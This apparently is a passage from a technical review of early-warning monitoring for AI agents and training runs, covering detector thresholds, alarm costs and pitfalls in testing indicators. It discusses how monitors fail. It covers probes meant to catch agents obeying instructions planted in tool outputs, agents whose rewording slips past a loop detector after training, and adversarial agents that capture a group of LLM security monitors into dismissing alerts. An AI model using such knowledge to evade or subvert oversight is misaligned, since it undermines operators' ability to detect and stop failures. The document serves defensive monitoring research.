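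These figures overstate the delays somewhat because eʰ is a conservative bound on the time between false alarms. For a threshold of 5, the bound is 148 samples, but JMP's CUSUM has false alarms 465 samples apart at that threshold, even though it watches for shifts in both directions. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a closer approximation by David Siegmund, which allows a lower threshold for the same false-alarm budget. With this approximation, the four alarms come at about +10, +21, 0 and +12. The order is the same, but the gaps are smaller, and the correlated precursors alarm only slightly later than the outcome metric.

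The assumption of a known shift matters more. Suppose the operator sets up the detector to expect all four precursors to move, but only one does. That one adds an average of 0.125 to the score per window, while each of the other three subtracts 0.125. The score therefore drifts down, and the detector may never flag the change. Running a separate detector on each precursor avoids this, though detection is still slow. With four detectors, the optical-network paper's threshold rises from 6.9 to ln(5 × 1,000) = 8.5, which lengthens the delay in detecting the shifted precursor from 55 windows to 68.

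### Delays on real text

Itkin's experiment gives an idea of how far real detectors fall short of the rule. It uses 2,700 texts written by language models, and human annotators marked a hallucination in 943 of them. Each token has 33 measurements, such as the probability the model gave that token. Itkin estimates that the measurements together carry 3.5 units of information per token, so the delay should be about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

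The fastest detector, a small neural network whose output feeds a CUSUM, took an average of 11.5 tokens to detect a hallucination, but this average covers only the 24% of hallucinations it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. Leaving out the misses also favours detectors that catch only the easy cases. Another detector in the same test took an average of 17.9 tokens but caught 40% of the hallucinations.

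Most of the gap arose because the network's score captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. Using those figures, the rule predicts 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two has to do with successive scores being far from independent, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.94. A CUSUM that treated the 33 measurements as independent and normally distributed did much worse, at 41 tokens.

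Itkin also added a new measurement that compared each sentence with five other answers from the same model. It contained information that the other 33 measurements lacked, but it did not make the detector faster because the detector's score did not capture that information. These results cover only single models and one collection of texts. However, signals from groups of agents are also correlated over time and seldom normally distributed, so an operator should treat the rule's delays as a guide to which signals are worth testing and must use healthy runs to set the threshold.

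### Error rates of the slowing-down indicators

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down, produce false alarms and missed detections. They used three records: a simulated population driven to collapse (40 measurements), a water flea population that experimenters pushed towards a crash (16), and a climate record from Antarctic ice (121). They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold bifurcation. They then simulated 500 new records from each model and checked how well each indicator distinguished the two groups.

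The indicator was Kendall's tau for the variance in a sliding window. It was compared with a likelihood method, which fits both models to a record and measures how much better the second one fits.

| Record | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: likelihood | False alarms at 90% caught: variance | Same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
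| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

On the water flea and ice records, variance detected about 5% of crashes at a 5% false-alarm rate, the same as an alarm that goes off at random. Autocorrelation also did little better than chance. One simulated stable system produced a tau of 0.7 for autocorrelation, a value that many studies would have reported as a warning.

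These conditions are favourable because every simulated crash followed a fold. They favour the likelihood method most, because it compares the same two models that generated the data. Its perfect score on the ice record shows that 121 measurements are enough to separate those two models, but not that the method would detect a real glaciation.

In the first row, the likelihood method catches 61% of crashes at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 25% for variance. But when the threshold is set to catch 90% of crashes, variance is slightly better, with false alarms in 49% of stable systems instead of 55%. Neither indicator is better at every threshold, so an operator has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable before choosing between them. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

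Boettiger and Hastings object to choosing a 5% false-alarm rate by habit. The convention comes from statistical testing, where a false positive is considered worse than a missed detection. Applied to early warnings, it means preferring a missed catastrophe to a false alarm. They recommend plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for the data at hand and using that curve to choose the alarm threshold.

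### Fast approaches leave less time

Warning time also depends on how fast conditions deteriorate. Pavithran and Sujith (2021) tested this in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, using a one-metre air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. Above roughly 600 watts of heating power, the air can develop loud, self-sustaining oscillations. The researchers raised the voltage at different constant rates and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second.

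Lag-1 autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations, while variance rose only at about the time they began. The warning time from autocorrelation fell as an inverse power of the rate at which the voltage rose, and Pavithran and Sujith conclude that at very high rates it may be too short for any control action. The oscillations also began at a higher power when the voltage rose faster. At 120 millivolts per second, they began about 470 watts above the expected point. This delay is of little help to the operator, because the system had already lost its stability by then.

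When a system approaches collapse faster, it moves further between measurements, which makes the trend in a signal steeper, but fewer measurements are available before the collapse. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, separated these effects in simulations of harvested populations, with 100 runs at each of eleven speeds. Faster harvesting gave stronger signals when they analysed only the last 240 or so measurements of every run, but slower harvesting gave stronger signals when they used each run's full record, because the records were longer. In one of their two models, the trend in the standard deviation hardly depended on speed.

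The second comparison better matches the situation of an operator who monitors a group of agents from the start. Suppose a precursor begins to change 60 windows before the onset and the detector needs 55 windows, which leaves a lead time of 5. If conditions deteriorate twice as fast, the precursor begins to change only 30 windows before the onset, and the alarm comes 25 windows late unless the detector needs fewer windows to detect the steeper trend. Operators have some control over how fast conditions change. Adding agents a few at a time, or raising their workload in steps, gives a detector more healthy and near-threshold data than making the whole change at once.

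### What an alarm costs: training runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the downsides of acting on an alarm during AI model training. The test used 100 training runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and 200 healthy runs of the same kind. Each run is a single process rather than a group of agents, but the monitoring task is the same. Monitors checked each run at up to four checkpoints, using only what the log contained by then, and could raise one alarm per run. The alarm thresholds allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, which is a generous limit.

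The best monitor in the comparison, a set of decision trees using statistics of the training curve, caught 41% of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that also read the run's configuration and description, caught 36%. A simple threshold on the model's divergence from a reference version caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because the same divergence had been used to define 38 of the 100 failures.

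They also report how much of a run's planned computation each monitor would have saved by stopping failed runs early, and how much work on healthy runs it would have thrown away. If a share π of runs fails, stopping at every alarm breaks even when

$$\pi \times \text{saved per failed run} = (1-\pi) \times \text{lost per healthy run}$$

The last column solves this for π.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run | Share of runs that must fail to break even |
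|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 75% |
| Gradient rule | 30% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Decision trees | 41% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 68% |

Even with the decision trees, automatic stopping discards more computation than it saves unless nearly half of all runs fail. If one run in ten fails, it saves 2% of a run's budget per run started and discards 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol catches almost the same share of failures as the logistic regression, but its false alarms discard nearly twice as much work from healthy runs. Hit rates and false-alarm rates alone would not show this difference, because the loss from a false alarm depends on how much of the run remains.

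The decision trees' alarms had a median lead of 60% of the run's budget, compared with 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a long lead suggests that the trees were identifying risky kinds of run from the start, rather than detecting early signs of a particular failure. Such alarms can still be useful, but they call for a different response, such as watching the run more closely.

### Choosing a threshold and a response

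*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a good detection policy as one that minimises the average loss from delay, subject to a limit on the loss from false alarms. An operator of AI agents can start from two costs. Let L be the loss that a timely stop prevents, C the cost of an unnecessary stop, and p the probability that an alarm is right. Stopping pays if

$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

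In the example of 1,000 windows, p is 14%, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if a failure does more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. That may well be true for a group of agents that can make payments, but probably not for a group that summarises documents, since its operator can run the task again. The two groups therefore need different thresholds even if their signals behave identically.

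The calculation should also account for the time needed to act. Ending a program takes seconds, but revoking the agents' access to outside systems or reversing their transactions can take much longer. An alarm that comes too late for the planned response is no better than a miss. If half of the 8 correct alarms come too late, only 4 prevent failures, and a failure has to be about twelve times as harmful as an unnecessary stop for stopping on every alarm to be worthwhile.

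Operators can inspect the system after each alarm and halt it only if the inspection confirms a problem. Suppose an unnecessary stop loses 1 unit and a timely stop prevents a loss of 5. If operators halt at all 57 or so alarms, of which 8 are correct, they prevent losses of 40 units but lose about 50 to unnecessary stops. Now suppose an inspection uses 0.1 units, clears nine out of ten false alarms and confirms 7 of the 8 correct ones. The inspections use about 6 units, the remaining unnecessary stops lose about 5, and the 7 timely stops prevent losses of 35. The net result improves from a loss of about 10 units to a gain of about 24, with the same signals and threshold.

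A single CUSUM score can have several thresholds, each triggering a different response. With the four independent precursors, a score of 3 could trigger an inspection and a score of 6.9 a halt. Between those scores, the operator could impose easily reversed limits, such as holding back payments or pausing messages between agents. By the logarithmic rule, the score reaches 3 about six windows after the precursors change, which is four windows before onset. It reaches 6.9 four windows after onset. Healthy groups would trigger an inspection at most about once every 20 windows. Whether the earlier warning justifies these false alarms depends on whether an inspector can reach a verdict and act on it within four windows.

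## Testing whether an indicator warns early

The calculations so far assume that an operator knows how a signal behaves before a failure. Someone has to measure this on recorded runs, and most measurement mistakes make an indicator seem to warn earlier or more reliably than it does.

### A fair comparison

A test that could settle whether precursors reveal instability before outcomes do has five steps:

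1. Write down the rule for the onset before looking at any signal.
2. Split the recorded runs into three sets: one for choosing and combining signals, one for setting thresholds and one for the final test. Keep all runs of the same task in the same set.
3. Use healthy runs from the second set to give every alarm the same false-alarm rate per run.
4. Replay the test runs, including the healthy ones, and let each alarm use only the data that existed at that moment.
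5. Report each alarm's false-alarm rate in the test set, the share of failures it missed, and its lead times, including negative ones.

The outcome metric also needs a good detector. Precursors can easily warn earlier than an alarm that waits for three bad rounds, so they should be compared with a faster detector, such as a CUSUM of wrong decisions.

Lead times mean little without the misses. Suppose 40 runs fail. One alarm goes off in 10 of them, with a median lead of 12 rounds, and another goes off in 36, with a median lead of 4. The first has the longer lead, but if operators need three rounds to respond, it is useful in at most 10 failures and the second in at least 18. With a response time a, a fairer score is

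$$\text{useful warnings} = \frac{\text{failures with a lead time of at least } a}{\text{all failures}}$$

The test also needs enough healthy runs, and Gao (2026) calculates the minimum in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent healthy runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ. This bound first drops below 5% at m = 59. By the same formula, limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% with the same confidence takes 299 healthy runs. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent runs, because they tend to resemble one another.

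Gao tested monitors that read a single agent's activations and predicted whether it would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had thresholds set for 10% false alarms but produced 19% and 20% on new cases. A second benchmark had only 23 healthy cases for setting thresholds, and even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29, so Gao set no threshold for it.

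Failures are usually rarer than healthy runs, so an indicator's apparent lead may be due to chance. Suppose a leading indicator alerts before the outcome detector in 14 of 20 failures and after it in the other 6. If each were equally likely to alert first, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 12% of the time.

### Repetitive text as a test case

PREWARN, De Negri and colleagues' protocol for single language models, follows most of these steps. It sets each monitor's threshold on one set of responses, runs the monitor on another set, and compares its first alarm with the onset of the failure. It also includes a chance reference, which is an alarm that goes off at random tokens within the same false-alarm budget. This reference is needed because when a failure starts late, any alarm has plenty of time to go off before it by luck.

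De Negri and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Between 3% and 9% of the test responses ended in a repetitive loop. The probes in the table use the models' activations. The method they are compared with counts repeated phrases in the text, so it measures the failure itself. The share of all loops with a warning is the published share of loops that triggered an alarm, multiplied by the share of those alarms that came before the loop began. Lead times are medians over the loops that triggered an alarm.

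| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops with a warning, 1% false alarms | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| Same, 5% false alarms | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same, 10% false alarms | 75% | 72% | 38% |
| Same, random alarms at 5% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Lead time of the probe at 5%, in tokens | +172 | +137 | −108 |
| Lead time of the phrase count at 5%, in tokens | −148 | −231 | −192 |

The probes warned before most loops in two of the three models at a false-alarm budget of 5%, but in none at 1%. They were earlier than the phrase count on all three models, even on Mistral, where they usually detected loops late. A precursor therefore beat the outcome metric at the same false-alarm rate, for one kind of failure in individual models.

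That lead could be smaller against a faster phrase count or a timer. De Negri and colleagues chose the phrase count's settings by how much it flagged just before the onset, which favoured long windows, so a version built for speed might detect loops sooner. They also did not test a timer that goes off after a fixed number of tokens. It might have preceded many of the loops on Apertus and Llama, which usually began after a healthy response would have ended. The only length rule they tested, described earlier, goes off at the length limit and so never gives early warning.

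AUROC does not measure timing here because it ranks each response by its highest token score, wherever that score occurs. To show how much timing can vary at the same AUROC, De Negri and colleagues shuffled one probe's scores within each response, which leaves the highest score and the AUROC unchanged. After shuffling, about 95% of first alarms came before the onset. When they instead deleted every score except the highest, about 1% did.

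AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing among real probes. Across 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly (Kendall's tau of 0.33) with the ranking by the share of the last 256 tokens before onset that each probe flagged in the test. When De Negri and colleagues instead ranked the probes by that share on the earlier data, the agreement was 0.94, which makes it a better basis than AUROC for choosing a probe to give warnings.

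Performance dropped on programming and medical prompts, which De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. The thresholds produced false alarms in fewer than 1% of healthy responses, but the first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of the loops the probe caught on Llama and 12% of those it caught on Mistral.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can score well by identifying hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the Django web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens during each run and assigns it its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90.

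The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs compare two runs of the same task, which have equal scores and count half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5 because all runs have the same score.

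In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task (and the same model),

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}}$$

In the example, w is 0.18, but in benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of tasks it is below 0.0007. In those benchmarks, a monitor that went from guessing to perfect prediction within every task would raise the first term by less than 0.0004. The pooled score therefore barely reflects the ability an operator needs when deciding whether to stop a run.

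Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured pooled and within-task AUROC on large collections of repeated runs by single agents, mostly on programming tasks. In one collection of about 80,000 runs, an oracle given only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within tasks. Monitors that used the run itself were also much weaker within tasks. Using only the first few turns, they generally had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55, whether they monitored the agent's behaviour or its activations.

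Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the signal grew, with the within-task score rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The signal was also stronger for weaker models. In a comparison of 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and no better than chance for the two strongest.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how good a monitor would have to be by replaying recorded runs with artificial monitors of known quality that could stop a run after five turns. Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In another collection of runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at those budgets. These thresholds apply only when a failed run wastes tokens and does no other harm.

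The same result supports using difficulty scores to allocate effort. With a budget of 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, attempting the tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking them by another model's success rate relative to each task's token use, and attempting the highest-ranked first, solved 167. Some of that gain came from knowing each task's average token use in advance, which an operator would have to estimate. A score that can't identify which run is failing may still help an operator decide when to use a stronger model, schedule a human review or decline the job.

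PREWARN does not remove this confound. The probes that De Negri and colleagues adapted most closely to Apertus flagged many tokens more than a thousand positions before the loop began, and may have been detecting prompts that tend to cause loops. For groups of agents, the number of agents and the connections between them can predict failure, just as the task can. The remedy is to run the same group on the same task many times and compare the runs that failed with those that did not.

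### Systems chosen because they collapsed

In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested partly on an expert witness's testimony that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the offender's description. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance that an innocent person matches as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The two differ because a large population may contain several matches.

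*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a related error in research on tipping points. Researchers often test an indicator on historical records of lakes, populations or climates that they chose because a collapse had occurred. Some of those systems may have been stable and collapsed by chance, with no gradual loss of stability for an indicator to detect.

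Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that returns to a stable size after most disturbances but dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Of 20,000 simulated populations (the total is given as 1,000 in one place in the paper), 266 collapsed by chance. For each of these, they took 500 measurements ending just before the population crossed the critical size, calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window half as long as the record, and measured the trend with Kendall's tau. Both indicators rose more often and more strongly than in the simulations as a whole. A second population model gave the same result.

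A population far below its normal size is pulled strongly back towards it, so it can reach the critical size only through a quick run of losses. During that run, each measurement is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both the autocorrelation and the variance at the end of the record even though recovery has not slowed down.

The population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the alarm was raised, so its later collapse doesn't show that the alarm was right. Many populations that went through a similar dip did recover, but a study that includes only collapses leaves them out. In the earlier example of 1,000 time windows, someone who examined only the 10 windows before a failure would find alarms in 8 of them and miss the 50 false alarms.

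Cutting the record off before the final dip doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows exactly where the dip begins and an earlier cut could also remove a real signal. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with model fitting, as in their other study. This method detected no approaching tipping point in any of the 266 records, although they warn that the bias may affect it too. They mainly recommend running replicated experiments and keeping every run.

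Testing whether an indicator warns early is much easier with software agents than with lakes, because an operator can start 200 identical groups and save all the logs. Those logs include healthy runs, whereas a collection of incident reports contains only failures. The operator can therefore check how often a sudden excursion ends harmlessly. If few excursions of a given size do, an excursion of that size may even be a useful signal.

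### Leaks, labels and repeated tries

Some tests give an indicator information from the future. A 50-round window centred on round 100 includes data up to round 125, so an alarm based on that window must be dated to round 125. Checking every run when it is a quarter complete also uses future information, though less obviously, because the quarter mark isn't known until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that worked this way. Its pooled AUROC was 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

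Overlapping windows cause another leak. A 500-round run contains 451 windows of 50 rounds, but at most ten of them share no data. If an analyst splits these windows randomly between the training and test sets, nearly every test window has a close copy in the training set, and a classifier can score well by recognising the run. Assigning all windows from a run to the same set prevents this, and the uncertainty of the result should be calculated from the number of runs.

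An indicator can also contain part of the outcome even when every timestamp is correct. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after excluding predictions that came after the first evidence of treatment planning. The model may have been picking up the suspicions of doctors who had already ordered tests. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, so this may not explain the whole difference, and an updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar comparison.

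The same could happen with agents. If an operator senses trouble and starts asking the agents questions, the message count rises, and an alarm on message counts appears to predict a failure that the operator has already noticed. Testers can guard against this by ignoring all alarms raised after the first sign that anyone was investigating.

The onset must be dated without relying on the alarm or on when the operator noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that assessors judge the record as it stood at a series of times, with healthy cases mixed in. The assessors should not see the model's output or what happened later. If they find no problem at round 30 but find one at round 40, the onset lies between those rounds. An alarm at round 28 then counts as a warning and one at round 43 as a detection, while an alarm at round 35 could be either.

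When a language model labels the data, people should check when it says each event began, as well as whether the event occurred. De Negri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 find loops and mark where each began. Human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of its verdicts that a response was looping. But on Apertus they moved the onset in about a quarter of the confirmed cases, and in ten of 139 Claude had placed it 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. When the marked onset is too late, a probe that detects a loop already under way appears to have predicted it. With corrected labels, the probes flagged a smaller share of the warning window, by up to 5 percentage points on familiar material and up to 12 on new material.

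Finally, when many indicators are tested on few failures, one can appear to work by chance. With five failing and five healthy runs, a useless indicator has a 1 in 252 chance of scoring every failing run above every healthy one. Clements and Ozgul tried 127 combinations of indicators on their predators. With 127 useless, unrelated indicators, the chance that at least one would separate the runs this way is about 40%. Their combinations overlapped, which makes a chance success less likely. Every window length and smoothing method that an analyst tries adds to the number of indicators tested.

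The cleanest protection against chance results is a final test set that the analyst uses only once. A correction for multiple tests also helps. Holm's method, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. One of their early monitors had a p-value of 0.027, which would have been significant as a single test but was not after the correction.

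### When someone acts on the alarm

Once operators respond to alarms, the log no longer shows how accurate the alarms are. Suppose an alarm correctly precedes 20 failures and the operator prevents 15 of them. The log then shows 5 failures and 15 apparent false alarms, so the alarm seems to be right only a quarter of the time. Retraining the alarm on that log would train it to ignore the patterns that correctly predicted the 15 prevented failures. To measure the alarm's accuracy, the operator has to record its output on runs where nobody responds, or ignore a random share of alarms in settings where a failure would do no harm.

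Acting on an accurate warning may not improve outcomes. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a critic, a small language model that predicts whether a run will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or sent it a warning. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks. On a set of difficult questions, however, one agent's success rate fell from 64% without the critic to 38.5% in the best of four versions with it. Another agent's success rate was 70% both without the critic and in the best version with it.

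Vasudev and colleagues compare each task's result with and without the critic:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds without it | Disruption | No change |

If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes and d the share of successes that it turns into failures,

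$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

The critic helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs the critic rescues and d is the share of successful runs it breaks. In a pilot of 50 household tasks in a simulated home, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same r and d, the critic would harm an agent that usually succeeds.

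Both rates probably overstate the critic's influence, because an agent's results vary from run to run even without one. If every task had a 50% chance of success and the critic did nothing, half the failures would become successes on a second run and half the successes would become failures. The net change would be close to zero, so it is the safer figure. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how much switching happens by chance.

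An indicator can also stop working if developers use it in training. If they penalise agents for sending near-duplicate messages in order to reduce looping, some agents may stop looping, but others may learn to reword the same point. The novelty score then stays high while the loop continues, even if no agent intended to evade detection. Less crude measures may also fail, since De Negri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model can hide a harmful state from a probe. Developers can keep some indicators out of training and, after every update, repeat the test on failures that they identify from outcomes.

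## Evidence from populations of language-model agents

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani planted adversaries in groups of language-model agents. They later checked whether variance and autocorrelation had provided early warning of the takeovers that followed.

### Twelve monitors and a committed minority

Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) act as security monitors. They all see the same alert, about data that left a company shortly after a permissions change, and each must either escalate it to a human or dismiss it. In every round the program draws twelve random pairs, so an agent makes about two decisions per round. Neither member of a pair sees the other's current choice. According to the instructions, a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. Each agent then records the interaction in its own five-slot memory, replacing the oldest entry.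 Agents influence one another only through these memories.

After 15 normal rounds, the program replaces up to six agents with adversaries that always dismiss and, in the main experiments, always give the same expert-sounding reason. A capture occurs when at least 75% of the honest agents' latest choices are dismissals at the end of three rounds in a row. Capture occurred within 20 rounds in none of the runs with one or two adversaries, in two of the four runs with three adversaries and two of the four with five, and in all four runs with four adversaries and all four with six.

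Testing single agents would have poorly predicted how these groups behaved. Alone, the model dismissed two almost identical alerts with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34. In groups of twelve without adversaries, the averages were 0.26 and 0.54. Most of the experiments use the second alert, which is deliberately ambiguous, so dismissing it isn't clearly a mistake.

### One warning in 18 captures

For the warning test, Magistrali and Shani re-examined 84 runs, 18 of which contained a capture. They removed the trend from the share of dismissals and calculated variance and autocorrelation in moving windows of six rounds. They then compared 24 windows from the last six rounds before a capture with 990 control windows.

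| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance | 0.582 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.576 |
| Both, combined by rank | 0.595 |

With a threshold that allowed false alarms in at most 10% of control windows, the variance alarm preceded one of 18 captures. An alarm that went off at random in 10% of windows would flag two or three of the 24 windows before a capture, so this result is no better than chance. The 10% limit also allows false alarms in many runs. Each of the 66 runs without a capture had 15 control windows, so if the windows were independent, a 10% rate per window would produce at least one false alarm in 79% of those runs. The windows overlap, which makes the true figure lower. Magistrali and Shani call the test exploratory and don't claim it provides a useful warning system.

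The short windows alone could explain this result. With six values per window, the standard error of an autocorrelation near zero is about 0.4. The standard error of a variance is about 63% of the variance, so even a doubling would be hard to detect.

There were also only 18 events. With 24 windows in one class and 990 in the other, the AUROC of a useless signal has a standard error of about 0.06, even if all the windows are independent. The combined score of 0.595 is therefore compatible with either no signal or a moderately useful one. Some of the events may also have been harmless, because they include groups without adversaries that met the capture rule by agreeing on a sensible answer, on alerts where the evidence favoured dismissal.

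Longer windows and more captures wouldn't help if the group's recovery from disturbances doesn't slow before a capture. Magistrali and Shani fitted a model of how agents respond to one another, and it has a single stable state. In this model, each update shrinks a departure from the group's normal average to 47% of its size with no adversaries and to 31% with six. Adversaries speed up recovery because they react to nobody and pass no disturbance on. The theory of critical slowing down would then predict a fall in the autocorrelation of the group's average, which was only 0.02 in normal rounds.

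With a single stable state, a capture can be a chance streak around a raised average. In one set of six runs with six adversaries, the honest agents dismissed with an average probability of 0.70, and capture took 19.7 rounds on average. If six agents each dismiss 70% of the time, independently, at least five of them do so in a share p = 0.42 of rounds. The average wait for three such rounds in a row is

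$$\frac{1-p^3}{p^3(1-p)} \approx 22 \text{ rounds}$$

so chance alone would produce captures at about the observed pace. Captures also occurred without any adversaries, in one of eight runs in one batch and in three of eight in another.

The recovery experiments also suggest that there is only one stable state. When Magistrali and Shani replaced six adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, average dismissal returned to about 0.53, close to where it had started. A second stable state would have kept at least some of the groups at the higher level. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The model is guaranteed to have only one stable state if a measure of its steepness is below 1. The estimate is 0.904, but its 95% interval, 0.78 to 1.02, extends above 1.

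If captures are chance streaks, they don't fit the definition of instability as a self-reinforcing departure, and the failed test is weak evidence about groups that tip. The naming populations that Ashery and colleagues studied would be better for repeating the test, because in those populations a large enough minority switched the whole group.

### Forecasting from normal operation

Magistrali and Shani had more success in predicting how far a given number of adversaries would shift a group. Their method requires only logs from normal operation:

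1. Take the adversary-free rounds of twelve runs and sort the honest agents' decisions by d, the number of dismissals among the five partner choices in the agent's memory.
2. Average the dismissal probability for each d. The result, g(d), is the response function.
3. Suppose that honest agents dismiss with average probability m, and that k of the N agents are adversaries. The share of dismissals that an honest agent sees among its partners is then

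$$\phi = \frac{k+(N-k-1)\,m}{N-1}$$

4. Treat the five remembered choices as independent, and average the response function over them:

$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$

5. Find the fixed point, which is the value m* for which F(m*) = m*.

The forecast is the fixed point because it is the only average at which agents would respond to what they see by dismissing as often as before.

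For the first of the two alerts, g(d) is 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.66 as the number of dismissals in memory rises from zero to five. Without adversaries, the solution of the equation is m* = 0.24. Adding six adversaries raises the share of dismissals that an honest agent sees to 0.65, which raises its own dismissal probability to 0.41. Honest agents then see more dismissals from one another, so their average dismissal probability rises to 0.46, then 0.47, and settles at 0.48.

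Magistrali and Shani fixed their forecasts for the second alert before running the attacks, with four runs for each number of adversaries. (These forecasts used a simpler φ that counts an agent among its own possible partners, which changes them by about 0.01 at most.)

| Adversaries | Forecast dismissal probability | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
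| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.005 |

Success required an error of at most 0.05 in at least two of the three cases. This is easy to meet, since a constant guess of 0.65 would have passed. The average errors are more informative. The response function was off by 0.006 on average, compared with 0.029 for the constant guess and 0.018 for a straight line through results from actual attacks with one, three and six adversaries. Predictions from logs without any attack were therefore more accurate than interpolation between attacks, although Magistrali and Shani had used the outcomes of those attacks to choose what kind of model to fit.

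Errors below 0.01 were partly due to luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Agents responded more strongly to a given memory than the curve implied, but their memories held fewer dismissals than the equation assumed. A second batch of eight runs with four adversaries averaged 0.633 instead of 0.658, a difference several times larger than the errors in the table. Across seven attacks on groups of 12, 24 and 48 agents, the same curve was consistently about 0.03 too high.

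The first alert exposed a more serious weakness. A group that rarely comes near a takeover provides little data on how it would behave near one. The equation gives 0.48 for six adversaries, but the measured average was about 0.55 in five-round attacks and 0.58 in thirty-round ones. Magistrali and Shani made this comparison afterwards, as a diagnosis. Attacks make memories with four or five dismissals common, but the normal log contained only 97 decisions by agents with four and 11 by agents with five. In an artificial population with two stable states, the method correctly predicted that a takeover would last when the normal log covered the steep part of the response curve. When the log missed that part, the method extrapolated a flat curve.

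### A forecast without a date

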